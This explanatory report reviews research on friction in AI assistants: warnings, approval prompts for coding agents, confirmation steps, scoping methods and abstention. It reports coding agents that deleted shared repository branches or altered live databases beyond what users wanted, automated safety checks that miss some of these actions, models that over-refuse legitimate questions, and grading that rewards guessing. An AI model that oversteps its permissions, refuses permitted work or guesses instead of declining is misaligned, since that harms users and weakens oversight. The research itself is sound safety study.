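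The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing the mental effort people reported. Participants, however, thought the what-if questions were more helpful. A plausible reason is that looking for assumptions directs attention to faults already in the plan, while imagining a different step can be interesting without exposing any faults. Ghosh and colleagues also conclude that combining the exercises may be ineffective or even harmful.

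This suggests an improvement to the confirmation step for ordering aspirin, which otherwise checks only whether the order matches the user's wishes. The step could also state the relevant assumption, that the buyer takes no other medicine that affects bleeding. The experiment did not involve ordering medicine. The user would also still need to know that escitalopram affects bleeding, but the assistant could list such drugs so that the user would only have to recognise one.

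Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, found that an added planning step improved the work itself. The Microsoft researchers had 297 people in the United States write two professional briefs with an AI assistant, one on whether a city should give its employees a four-day week and the other on how a large client should introduce hybrid working. For the first brief, about half the participants had to go through two planning panels before the assistant wrote a draft. The first panel covered the message, intended reader and desired effect, and the second covered the analysis, structure and points to consider. The assistant generated the options in the panels from each participant's request.

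A language model that the researchers had calibrated against human ratings scored the planned briefs about 0.09 points higher on a scale from 1 to 4, a small but statistically reliable gain. Human raters saw a larger difference of 0.44 points in a sample of 107 briefs. However, the briefs written with the panels had more headings, which may have influenced the human raters. The researchers had removed the formatting for the model because headings affected its scores, but the human raters read the briefs with formatting.

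People who planned with the panels spent an average of 27.8 minutes on the first brief, compared with 16.4 minutes for the others. They reported a heavier mental load and felt less in control. They also rated the AI about a third of a point less helpful on a five-point scale, although their work was better. On the second brief, which everyone wrote without the panels, the people who had used them earlier still scored 0.07 points higher and took no longer than the rest. They had also learned to give the assistant clearer goals and to break the task into parts.

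These panels gather information that the assistant needs, unlike a reminder to be careful. A model can't write well for a city council without the information that the council is the reader, which the user can supply. Asking patients which medicines they take serves the same purpose. A pause that only invites people to doubt an answer adds no information, which may be why such pauses tend to change people's beliefs more than their work. This explanation is untested, because no one has compared such panels and pauses on the same task.

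Both Kewenig and colleagues and Ghosh and colleagues found that people's opinion of a design was a poor guide to how well it worked. A maker who tests products in the usual way, and keeps only the steps that users rate highly, could easily discard the useful ones. Useful steps don't have to be unpleasant, though, since the questions about assumptions added no measurable load.

### Making the answer harder to reach

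A designer can also leave the AI's answer unchanged but put a barrier in front of it. In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested a barrier of just one extra click. They recruited 100 people to answer 60 multiple-choice questions on American foreign policy, elementary mathematics, computer science and biology. Every participant could press a button to see which answer a language model would choose.

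People in the friction group had to press a second button to confirm that they wanted to see the model's output, but only on topics where they had beaten the model's expected score in a warm-up quiz. A message beside the button compared the two scores. Of the 53 people in the group, 49 had to make the extra click in mathematics, 42 in foreign policy, 12 in computer science and none in biology.

People with the extra click consulted the model significantly less, and their accuracy did not change significantly. Collins and colleagues take this as a sign that friction can encourage people to solve problems themselves. The accuracy result is encouraging, but with about 50 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest loss of accuracy. Some participants also said they had looked at the model's answer out of curiosity or to double-check their own. Fewer clicks of that sort would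 be weak evidence of reduced overreliance.

More importantly, people in the friction group also consulted the model less on biology questions, which never required the extra click. Collins and colleagues call this a spillover. People who had read that the model was worse than they were at mathematics may have assumed it was also worse at biology, or they may have become more confident in themselves. Participants' ratings at the end of the study fit both explanations, with lower estimates of the model's accuracy and generally higher confidence in their own.

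People cut back on the model's help in biology, where they had the most to gain from it because nobody had beaten the model on that topic in the quiz. For a general assistant, the opposite danger is that targeted warnings make users trust unmarked answers too much. A strong warning about medicines could lead people to stop using the assistant for subjects on which its maker has tested it thoroughly. One experiment can't show which reaction is more common, and both may occur among different users. A maker who adds friction to one topic therefore needs to measure what happens on the others.

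Collins and colleagues cannot separate the effect of the click from the effect of the message. The message may have accounted for most of the effect, in which case a maker could drop the second button and just show people the scores. The maker would also need better scores, because the quiz had only five questions on each topic. Someone who knows 60% of a subject will get at least four out of five right about a third of the time. If the model's true accuracy were 70%, many of those people would wrongly read that they were better than the model. The researchers acknowledge that the quiz gives only a rough estimate of expertise.

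Chen and Gero tested much stronger barriers, and their results show the drawbacks. Each of their 24 participants wrote short paragraphs with six experimental chatbots, with ordinary ChatGPT and without AI. The table lists the six designs and how much each raised people's sense that the writing was their own, compared with ChatGPT.

| Design | What the user has to do | Rise in ownership (5-point scale) |
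|---|---|---|
| Elenchus | Work from the model's questions, because it gives no answers | 2.25 |
| Think Multiplier | Write at least 20 words to get a reply about half as long | 1.92 |
| Less is More | Build the text from replies of one sentence | 1.38 |
| Timer Lockout | Unlock the reply again every 15 seconds | 1.21 |
| User Echo | Draft a response before the model replies | 1.04 |
| Hold Reveal | Hold down four keys to keep the reply visible | 1.00 |

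All six designs increased workload and took longer than ChatGPT. With ChatGPT, writing a paragraph took 3.15 minutes on average. Think Multiplier added 3.41 minutes and Elenchus 2.96, so each roughly doubled the time. On average, all six also took longer than writing without AI.

In return, people felt more ownership of their paragraphs, and with most of the designs they remembered them better. ChatGPT users recalled 38% of what they had written, compared with about 78% for Elenchus users and 88% for people who wrote unaided. That improvement could justify three extra minutes for a student learning to argue a case. But Chen and Gero chose topics that required no factual knowledge and did not count errors, so their results don't show whether any of the designs would stop someone from accepting a false answer about a drug.

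The experiments show how quickly people find ways around a barrier. One participant met the 20-word minimum by adding long strings of repeated letters to an ordinary request, and another pasted in text that the model had written earlier. With Less is More, people sent an average of about six prompts per paragraph, compared with about two for ChatGPT. Some used the extra prompts to build an argument, asking first for a thesis, then for a claim, then for evidence. Some people responded to the same limit with careful work and others with padding, and a developer could not tell the two apart by prompt length alone.

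Think Multiplier and User Echo both made people write something first, but Think Multiplier caused the largest rise in frustration and User Echo the smallest. One participant complained that Think Multiplier made them "supply 100 words to get back 50 words". Timer Lockout was nearly as frustrating as Think Multiplier because the text kept disappearing while people were reading it. People seem to accept required writing more easily when the model visibly uses it, as User Echo did by commenting on the person's draft and building on it.

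### The limits of short experiments

Almost all of these results come from a single sitting. Participants in Bo and colleagues' study usually finished in under ten minutes, and those in Chen and Gero's used each design for one paragraph. Kewenig and colleagues also tested participants' memory three days after the writing session. The group that had used the planning panels remembered the topic of the first brief more often (64.6% against 45.6%), but only about half of each group came back for the test. These results don't show how people respond after seeing a warning many times, when they may have stopped reading it.

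Most of the participants were also paid recruits with little at stake. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, the average bonus for correct answers was seven cents. Kewenig and colleagues offered £20 for each of the best briefs, but about four in ten participants still copied the wording of the second task into the chatbot. A patient worried about bleeding would probably take more care, but might also be frightened, in a hurry or unable to judge the answer. A puzzle about beans can't reproduce those conditions.

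Researchers measure reliance partly because real harm is rare. In the worked example, 50 requests in 10,000 led to an error. An experimenter would need about 70,000 requests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a warning prevents a fifth of those errors. Among the riskiest requests, where 4% go wrong, about 8,500 per group would be enough. If half of the requests went wrong, fewer than 400 per group would be enough. An academic team can run an experiment of that last size, so it gives participants plenty of bad advice and counts how often they follow it. A company with millions of users could run the larger experiments.

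None of these experiments tested steering toward validated uses. The closest were the reliability cards, which described the assistant's reliability on particular tasks, and the extra click, which appeared on topics where the model's expected score was below the user's. But no one in either experiment could switch to a scoped mode with its own tests or to a human expert. A direct test would randomly assign people who ask about drug interactions to receive the ordinary answer, the answer with a warning, a scoped mode or a referral to a pharmacist. It would then compare what they finally did, including those who gave up or took their question to another assistant.

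## What happens when people must approve prompts repeatedly

Participants in those experiments saw each warning or question only a few times. Programmers who use a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software for them, may face dozens of confirmation steps in one sitting. Coding agents therefore offer better evidence on habituation.

A programmer gives a coding agent a goal, such as fixing a failing test. The agent reads the relevant files, edits them, runs a command, and uses the result to choose its next step. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can read files without permission because reading changes nothing. But Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that, under the original default settings, the agent had to ask for approval before every file edit and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). The user can approve a command, refuse it,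 or tell the agent not to ask again about commands of that kind.

Approval prompts exist because agents sometimes do more than the user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. Another tried to alter the structure of a live database. A user who reads the prompt can stop the command before it runs, but people who click "approve" all day stop reading closely, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue.

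### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how closely people read permission prompts. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

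Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the check disagreed, which gives the full breakdown:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The check and the testers together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so they were a poor backup for it. Six refusals are too few to estimate the 5% rate precisely, and people who saw only an occasional prompt might read it more carefully than testers who had to answer every one.

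Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they refused about 5%, while the check's success rate stayed the same. This decline is consistent with habituation, although Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when the dangerous command would appear. People who rush through prompts may also reach the fiftieth sooner, which would explain some of the decline.

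Fatigue within a session can explain only a small part of the failure. If the testers had kept refusing 17% of the commands, they would still have approved five out of six. Some may have brought the habit of approving from earlier work. Others may not have understood the command or cared what happened to a computer that wasn't theirs. Showing fewer prompts would help with habit, but it wouldn't help someone who can't tell that a command is dangerous.

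### How people treat prompts in their own work

In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic, whose earlier figure was 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are inattentive, because most commands are safe. If 3% of commands were bad and users refused only those, they would approve 97%. The experiment avoids this problem because refusing was always the right answer to the dangerous command.

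Many users find ways to avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either turned permission checks off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had also written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python. Since an agent can write a Python program to do almost anything, such a rule removes most of the protection.

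OpenAI describes the same behaviour among users of Codex, its coding agent. Some switch to a mode without restrictions, some write rules that are too broad, and some approve commands they don't fully understand. At OpenAI, a sizable minority of users allowed every command that began with "python".

Because of these workarounds, the experiment may overstate how much protection prompts give in practice. Every tester saw the dangerous command, but a programmer who has set a broad auto-approval rule might never see it.

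The prompts also take time. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and each prompt takes five seconds to answer. People who refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands would then spend about ten hours answering prompts to stop one dangerous command.

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, so they evidently engage with them rather than approving everything by reflex. A plan appears less often than a permission prompt and describes the work as a whole, so a user can compare it with what they had in mind. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach or want to add a requirement, so the rejection rate doesn't show whether they would notice a dangerous step.

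### Is the automated check safer in practice?

Anthropic also compared manually approved sessions with sessions that used the automated check. It included only sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage at least comparable to deleting records from a company's live database. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those that used the automated check.

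Those percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the risk of an ordinary session. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each type, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 automated ones. The flagged sessions would include 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful automated ones, so the automated check would look slightly worse. If the systems flagged equal numbers of each type, the automated check would look much better. Anthropic does not report how many sessions of each type its systems flagged.

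Users also chose their own mode. Programmers who work on live systems may prefer to approve each command themselves, which would make manual approval look more dangerous than it is. The model that graded the sessions may also have missed some of the same dangers as the automated check, which relies on a model too. McDermid and colleagues warn about this kind of shared failure.

Everyone in the experiment faced a dangerous command, so the mix of users and tasks matters less. But the testers were not protecting their own code, and those who felt safe in the test environment may have approved a command they would have refused at work.

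The commands in the experiment were also clearly dangerous. Anthropic reports that in an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, the check missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. The user is better placed to judge what they agreed to. Some of the 52 cases were included because an employee had refused the action, so people do sometimes catch these mistakes.

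Anthropic accepts that the automated check may be less safe for someone who reads every prompt carefully, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems. The evidence supports only the conclusion that the check catches far more blatant dangers than people do when they are clicking through a long series of prompts.

Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. On 22 October, it announced that the check would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. The company benefits when customers can leave an agent running, and it reports that business users of the new mode ship about 25% more code changes. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that constantly asking people for approval doesn't keep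 them safe. But he points out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the company's security results.

Older research on browser warnings suggests that laboratory studies can overstate how often people click through. In two such studies, between 55% and 80% of participants clicked through a Firefox security warning. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded people's ordinary browsing and found that only 33% clicked through a similar warning. In one of the laboratory studies, 46% of participants said they had continued because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

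People heeded the warning about 1.5 to 3.4 times as often in ordinary browsing, although changes to its wording may explain part of the difference. If the same were true of permission prompts, programmers protecting their own code might refuse up to 46% of dangerous commands. That would be much higher than 13.6%, but still only about half the check's rate.

### Browser warnings that people heed

Akhawe and Felt's study covered 25.4 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Some were about sites that spread malicious software, and others were about phishing sites, which trick people into giving away information such as passwords. A third type, the connection warning, appears when the browser can't verify a site's identity, which could mean someone is intercepting the data. The table shows how often people continued to the site despite each type of warning.

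| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Connection | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The low figures for the first two types show that warnings can work outside the laboratory. These warnings were almost always right, whereas connection warnings often appear because a harmless site has been set up badly. People who see connection warnings regularly therefore learn that nothing bad happens when they continue.

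In Chrome, people dismissed the most common connection error fastest. They clicked through it 82% of the time, and about half of those dismissals took less than 1.7 seconds. For expired security certificates, a rarer error, they clicked through 57% of the time, and half of the dismissals took up to 2.7 seconds. Akhawe and Felt consider this consistent with warning fatigue. However, an expired certificate may also get more attention because it affects a site that used to work normally.

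Extra clicks did little to stop people from bypassing browser warnings. Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users bypassed them more often. Firefox's connection warning took three clicks, and 84% of people who made the first two also made the third. Once people have decided to continue, asking "Are you sure?" rarely changes their minds. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues) puts the benefit of extra steps at between 2% and 15%, depending on how complex they are.

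A browser can also avoid repeating a warning by remembering for a while that someone chose to continue to a site. In *A Week to Remember*, Weinberger and Felt tested six rules for how long Chrome should remember this decision, ranging from one browsing session to three months. People heeded between 56% and 70% of warnings, depending on the rule. Weinberger and Felt also cite a brain-scanning experiment in which people processed a security message less thoroughly after seeing it once, with a large drop after 13 exposures.

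Part of that variation may come from how researchers count warnings. Suppose someone heeds a warning about one site but visits another nine times despite its warning. If the browser warns them every time, they ignore nine out of ten warnings. If it remembers their first decision, they ignore one out of two, although they visit the same sites. A higher rate of heeding warnings therefore doesn't always mean people are more careful.

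Remembering a decision is also risky if the decision was wrong. Chrome adopted a fixed time limit so that mistakes would not last forever. Claude Code's "don't ask again" option carries the same risk, especially when one decision covers a whole class of commands. A rule that allows only a code formatter is much safer than one that allows every Python program.

Felt and colleagues changed the warning itself. They used simpler words, made the safe option a bright blue button, and put the link to continue behind a button labelled "Advanced". In a field experiment, the share of warnings that people heeded rose from 31% to 58%. The new wording alone raised it only to 32%. After Chrome released the design to everyone, the share rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later.

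That lasting improvement contrasts with the decline in the Claude Code experiment, and a likely reason is how often people saw the messages. Most Chrome users saw no more than one connection warning a month, whereas some of Anthropic's testers saw more than 50 prompts in a session. People can evidently keep responding to a warning for months if it rarely appears.

The redesign worked by making the safe choice obvious, but it did not make people well informed. When Felt and colleagues asked survey respondents what might happen if someone ignored the warning while checking email, only 49% chose the right answer from two options, no better than guessing. Steering people this way is reasonable when leaving a site is nearly always safe. But most of a coding agent's commands are useful, so a design that pushed people to refuse them would stop a lot of good work.

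### A drug alert that was hard to override

Hospitals have had the same trouble with alerts. When doctors order drugs by computer, the system can warn them about dangerous combinations, but it shows so many minor warnings that doctors ignore most alerts. A stronger alternative is a "hard stop", which blocks the order until the doctor takes another step, usually calling the pharmacy.

*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial of an alert that was nearly a hard stop. The alert warned about prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 doctors and nurse practitioners either to the alert or to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned them about the risk.

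The new alert blocked the order and told the clinician to stop one of the drugs, or to call the pharmacy if the antibiotic was urgently needed. Clinicians could also override it by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. They did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57% of the alerts, versus 13.5% in the comparison group. The effect on prescribing was large, but it was greatest in the first three months and then steadily declined.

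But the alert also delayed treatment that patients needed. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not receive it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The alerts in this group involved 52 patients, so about one in 13 had treatment delayed or omitted. The hospital's review board stopped the trial early.

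The patients' records showed no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused. Strom and Schinnar also couldn't tell whether the alert did more good than harm, because that would have required a further review of the patients who received both drugs. The 57% figure measures a change in behaviour, and nobody established how much bleeding it prevented.

The review board had initially been so confident in the alert that it questioned whether withholding it from the comparison group was ethical. This was understandable, because the interaction was dangerous and the alert offered ways to proceed. The trial shows that an emergency override does not remove the risk of blocking a legitimate request, because someone still has to recognise the exception and take the extra step in time.

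In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, Strom recommends using such alerts "extremely judiciously", where there is no alternative. One example is when a doctor prescribes isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects, to a pregnant patient. The problem is harder for the maker of a general assistant, because the assistant usually knows less about the patient than a hospital does and can't phone the pharmacy to settle a doubtful case.

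### Purchases and messages

Consumer agents use confirmation steps more sparingly than coding agents. Operator, an early OpenAI agent that used a web browser on people's behalf, could order groceries, book tables and manage email. Willison quotes its instructions in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*. They told it to ask before the final step of a task with outside effects, such as a purchase or a deletion, but not before intermediate steps, such as adding an item to a basket. A shopper would therefore see one prompt, when the whole order was ready to review.

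OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) shows why some confirmation was necessary. Without safeguards, the agent made 13 errors in 100 typical tasks. Users could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe, including an email sent to the wrong person and a medicine reminder set for the wrong date.

OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. On 607 test tasks, the agent asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. But asking prevents harm only if the user notices the mistake. The share of mistakes that confirmations stop is the share that the agent asks about, multiplied by the share of those that users catch:

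| Users catch this share of the mistakes they are asked about | Confirmations stop this share of all mistakes |
|---|---|
| 100% | 92% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 13.6%, as in the Claude Code experiment | 13% |

A 90% reduction is therefore plausible only if users catch nearly every mistake. OpenAI's figures measure how reliably the agent asks for approval, but not how well people respond.

Later agents ask more reliably about the most serious actions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports an asking rate of 91% overall, which the company considers an underestimate, and 100% for financial transactions. For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, thezvi's *GPT 5.5* reports 94% overall and almost 100% for financial transactions and high-stakes messages. But thezvi worries that these results may not carry over to dangers nobody thought to test.

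People will probably review a purchase more carefully than the testers reviewed a command, because they are spending their own money, know what they wanted to buy, and see the prompt only once per order. The browser research also suggests that people pay more attention to rare prompts. But they may still review carelessly. If 95 out of 100 proposed actions are right, approving is nearly always the correct choice, and people who use an agent for all their shopping and email could see many prompts a day.

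Prompts also don't show some mistakes, such as the drug interaction in the aspirin order. Users can easily notice the wrong shoes, but they will notice the wrong date on a medicine reminder only if the prompt shows the date and they remember the right one.

OpenAI added other forms of friction for more sensitive tasks. On sites such as email services, Operator had a "watch mode" that paused it if the user became inactive or left the page. This can ensure that someone is present, but not that they are paying attention. Operator also refused some tasks, including bank transactions and share trading. In tests, it declined 94% of the high-risk tasks it was supposed to refuse.

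In OpenAI's Codex, a second agent can review many requests for extra permissions, but the user must still directly approve letting Codex operate other apps on the computer. Reserving human approval for a few decisions makes sense given how people respond to frequent prompts, but each remaining prompt must then give the user enough information to recognise a mistake.

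## Tests of whether assistants keep to a scope and decline what they do badly

Scoped modes and competence refusals rely on the assistant to recognise requests it shouldn't take on, whereas a confirmation step leaves the decision to a user who may not notice a mistake. Researchers have tested whether assistants can keep to a purpose a developer has set, and whether they decline questions they would probably get wrong.

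### Four ways to limit an assistant to a purpose

A company may want a mode that answers only questions about medicines. The simplest method is an instruction in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before every conversation. A good model will then decline a request for a cover letter. But the model reads the user's message alongside the instruction, so an off-topic request that sounds medical may get through. The model may also read the instruction too strictly and refuse a legitimate question, such as whether a cough syrup affects driving.

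A separate filter checks each request before the assistant answers it. The filter takes no part in the conversation, which makes it harder to manipulate through dialogue, but it can block many legitimate requests. Delcourt, Baek and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two small Llama models. The best of these distinguished science and engineering questions from others more than 90% of the time. If 1,000 of 10,000 requests are off topic and a filter classifies 90% of each kind correctly, it blocks 900 off-topic requests and 900 of the 9,000 legitimate ones, so half of the requests it blocks are legitimate.

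Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards against misuse that pass some requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw this happen on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

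Further training on examples of requests to answer and requests to decline changes the model itself. This can keep an assistant within its scope more reliably than an instruction can, but the model may still accept kinds of off-topic requests that the examples left out. The developer also has to repeat the training for each new model.

Removing tools or data is the firmest way to limit an assistant's actions. An assistant without a purchasing tool can't order aspirin, however the user phrases the request, but it also can't place legitimate orders. It can still discuss aspirin, because the model keeps what it learned in training. Delcourt and colleagues note that a company building on someone else's model generally can't remove that knowledge. MIND, the escitalopram system, avoids this problem by answering only from its own source material.

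All of these methods require the maker to write down the scope before anyone can test it. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) reviewed 80 safety benchmarks for AI agents and found that most never state the requirements they test.

### OffTopicEval

*OFFTOPICEVAL* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) defined 21 assistants with narrow jobs, such as scheduling medical appointments or answering staff questions for a human resources department. Each system prompt included examples and set out the assistant's role, what it may and may not do, how to resist manipulation, and what to reply when a request is out of scope.

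Each assistant then received three kinds of request. GPT-5 wrote 50 in-scope questions for each assistant, and three people checked that they fit its scope. The plain off-topic requests were 3,351 factual exam questions, the same for every assistant. For the disguised requests, another model rewrote those exam questions to look in scope while keeping the underlying question.

The score combines acceptance and refusal. Lei and colleagues average the refusal rates for plain and disguised requests, then take the harmonic mean of that average and the acceptance rate:

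score = 2 × acceptance × refusal ÷ (acceptance + refusal)

The harmonic mean is low when either number is low, so an assistant that accepts everything or refuses everything scores zero. The table gives results in English for some of the models.

| Model | In-scope accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5 |
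| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
| Qwen-3 30B, reasoning | 82.1% | 99.5% | 93.1% | 88.6 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 93.3% | 39.4% | 10.8% | 39.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 99.5% | 25.5% | 1.6% | 23.8 |

Lei and colleagues name Mistral 24B and Qwen-3 235B as the strongest open models, although the reasoning version of Qwen-3 30B scored higher. Mistral and the larger Qwen model have similar scores, but Mistral turned away more than a quarter of the legitimate questions, while the larger Qwen accepted nearly all of them along with most of the disguised out-of-scope ones. The combined score doesn't show this difference, and a maker choosing between the two would need to know which fault does more harm in its product.

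Ordinary users are unlikely to disguise an exam question on purpose, so the plain requests are closer to how people usually drift off topic. But people also mix subjects innocently. Someone booking a check-up might ask whether to take aspirin beforehand, and a scheduling assistant could easily treat the question as part of the booking.

Accepting one off-topic request can also make a model more likely to accept others. Lei and colleagues first got models in a human resources role to accept a disguised off-topic request, then tried other requests. Llama-3.3 70B refused 99.6% of plain off-topic requests before it accepted the disguised one, and only 53.0% afterward.

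Two fixes each add a short text after the user's message. The first is an instruction to forget the text above, focus on the system prompt and then respond. It raised Llama-3.3 70B's score from 53.9 to 95.0, and the model still accepted 98.3% of legitimate questions. The second is an instruction to reduce the request to its simplest form before responding, which removes the disguise. It raised Llama-3.3 70B's score to 77.3 and GPT-5's from 89.0 to 92.2.

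However, the same text can make another model refuse many legitimate questions. With the reminder about the system prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused far more disguised requests, but its acceptance of legitimate questions fell from 96.7% to 56.6%. Mistral 24B improved in English, but its acceptance in Chinese fell from 75.4% to 30.5%. Developers therefore have to test such a fix on each model and in each language, using both legitimate and off-topic requests.

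The models in OffTopicEval date from 2025 or earlier. The nearest results for current models come from *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), which tests how workplace agents handle suspicious requests rather than off-topic ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.1% on safety and completed 84.2% of its legitimate tasks, while Gemini 4 scored 98.2% and completed 94.2%. These models evidently combine caution with usefulness fairly well, but the results don't show whether they would stick to one subject. The benchmark's combined score gives safety five times the weight of completion, so an agent that refused everything would presumably get about 83 out of 100, compared with zero on OffTopicEval.

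### Comparing the methods

Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, compared instructions, filters and training on the same tasks, using small open models. In one experiment, they limited Mistral 7B to text tasks such as summarising articles and judging the sentiment of reviews. The model had to refuse mathematics and programming, which its training included as examples of what to refuse, and other kinds of request that its training did not include.

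Ordinary fine-tuning trained the model to answer in-scope requests correctly and to reply "I cannot answer that" to the rest. Preference training showed it both replies and rewarded the appropriate one. The filter was a probe, a small classifier that accepts or rejects a request based on the model's internal activity. "Circuit breaker" training preserves the model's internal representation of in-scope requests and pushes the representation of other requests far from its original position, so the model can no longer answer them normally.

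| Method | In-scope wrongly refused | Off-topic refused, kinds seen in training | Off-topic refused, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% | 100% | 54% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Nearly every trained method refused the kinds of off-topic request it was trained on, so a test limited to those would make the methods look equally good. Fine-tuning improved the model's work on its own tasks and hardly ever blocked a legitimate request, but it let through most unfamiliar kinds of off-topic request. The probe stopped nearly all of those but wrongly refused almost a fifth of legitimate requests. When Yunis and colleagues swapped the roles of permitted and off-topic requests, limiting the model to mathematics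 and programming, the probe wrongly refused only 4% of legitimate requests, so its rate of false alarms depends heavily on the scope.

More varied training examples help. Fine-tuning became the best method for limiting a model to sentiment analysis when the training set included many kinds of off-topic request. Circuit breakers did better when the examples were less varied, and they resisted deliberate manipulation better, but they were hard to tune. The models in the study are old and small, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. Delcourt and colleagues also found that instructions worked poorly on other small models, while internal classifiers worked well. However, OffTopicEval shows that the best models of 2025 could follow a system prompt well.

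All these methods keep an assistant on a subject, but they don't ensure that its answers are right. A medicines mode could refuse every request for a cover letter and still give a wrong answer about aspirin and escitalopram.

### Trading coverage for accuracy

Researchers use the term abstention for a different skill, declining questions the assistant would get wrong. They measure it by coverage, the share of requests the assistant answers, and selective accuracy, its accuracy on the requests it answers.

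Suppose people ask an assistant 1,000 questions about medicines. It correctly answers 95% of the 600 easy questions, 80% of the 250 harder ones, and 40% of the 150 hardest.

| What the assistant declines | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 83% | 830 | 170 |
| The hardest 150 | 85% | 91% | 770 | 80 |
| The hardest 400 | 60% | 95% | 570 | 30 |
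| 400 at random | 60% | 83% | 498 | 102 |

Declining the hardest 150 questions prevents 90 errors and withholds 60 correct answers. Declining the next 250 as well prevents only 50 more errors and withholds another 200 correct answers, which is four correct answers for each error prevented. The last row has the same coverage as the one above it but no gain in accuracy, because the assistant can't tell hard questions from easy ones, so declining only reduces the number it answers.

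### Why grading teaches models to guess

The right amount of declining depends on how bad an error is. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *L* points, and declining scores zero. An answer with probability *p* of being right is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, so answering pays only when *p* is above *L* ÷ (1 + *L*). If an error costs three points, the threshold is 75%, and if it costs nine, the threshold is 90%. Here are the total scores for the assistant in the example:

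| What the assistant declines | Errors cost nothing | Errors cost 3 points | Errors cost 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 830 | 320 | −700 |
| The hardest 150 | 770 | 530 | 50 |
| The hardest 400 | 570 | 480 | 300 |

Benchmarks that score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer reward models for answering every question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, found that the vast majority of popular benchmarks grade this way. Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data, methods and the model they release, so over time they select for models that guess. On a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to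 answer.

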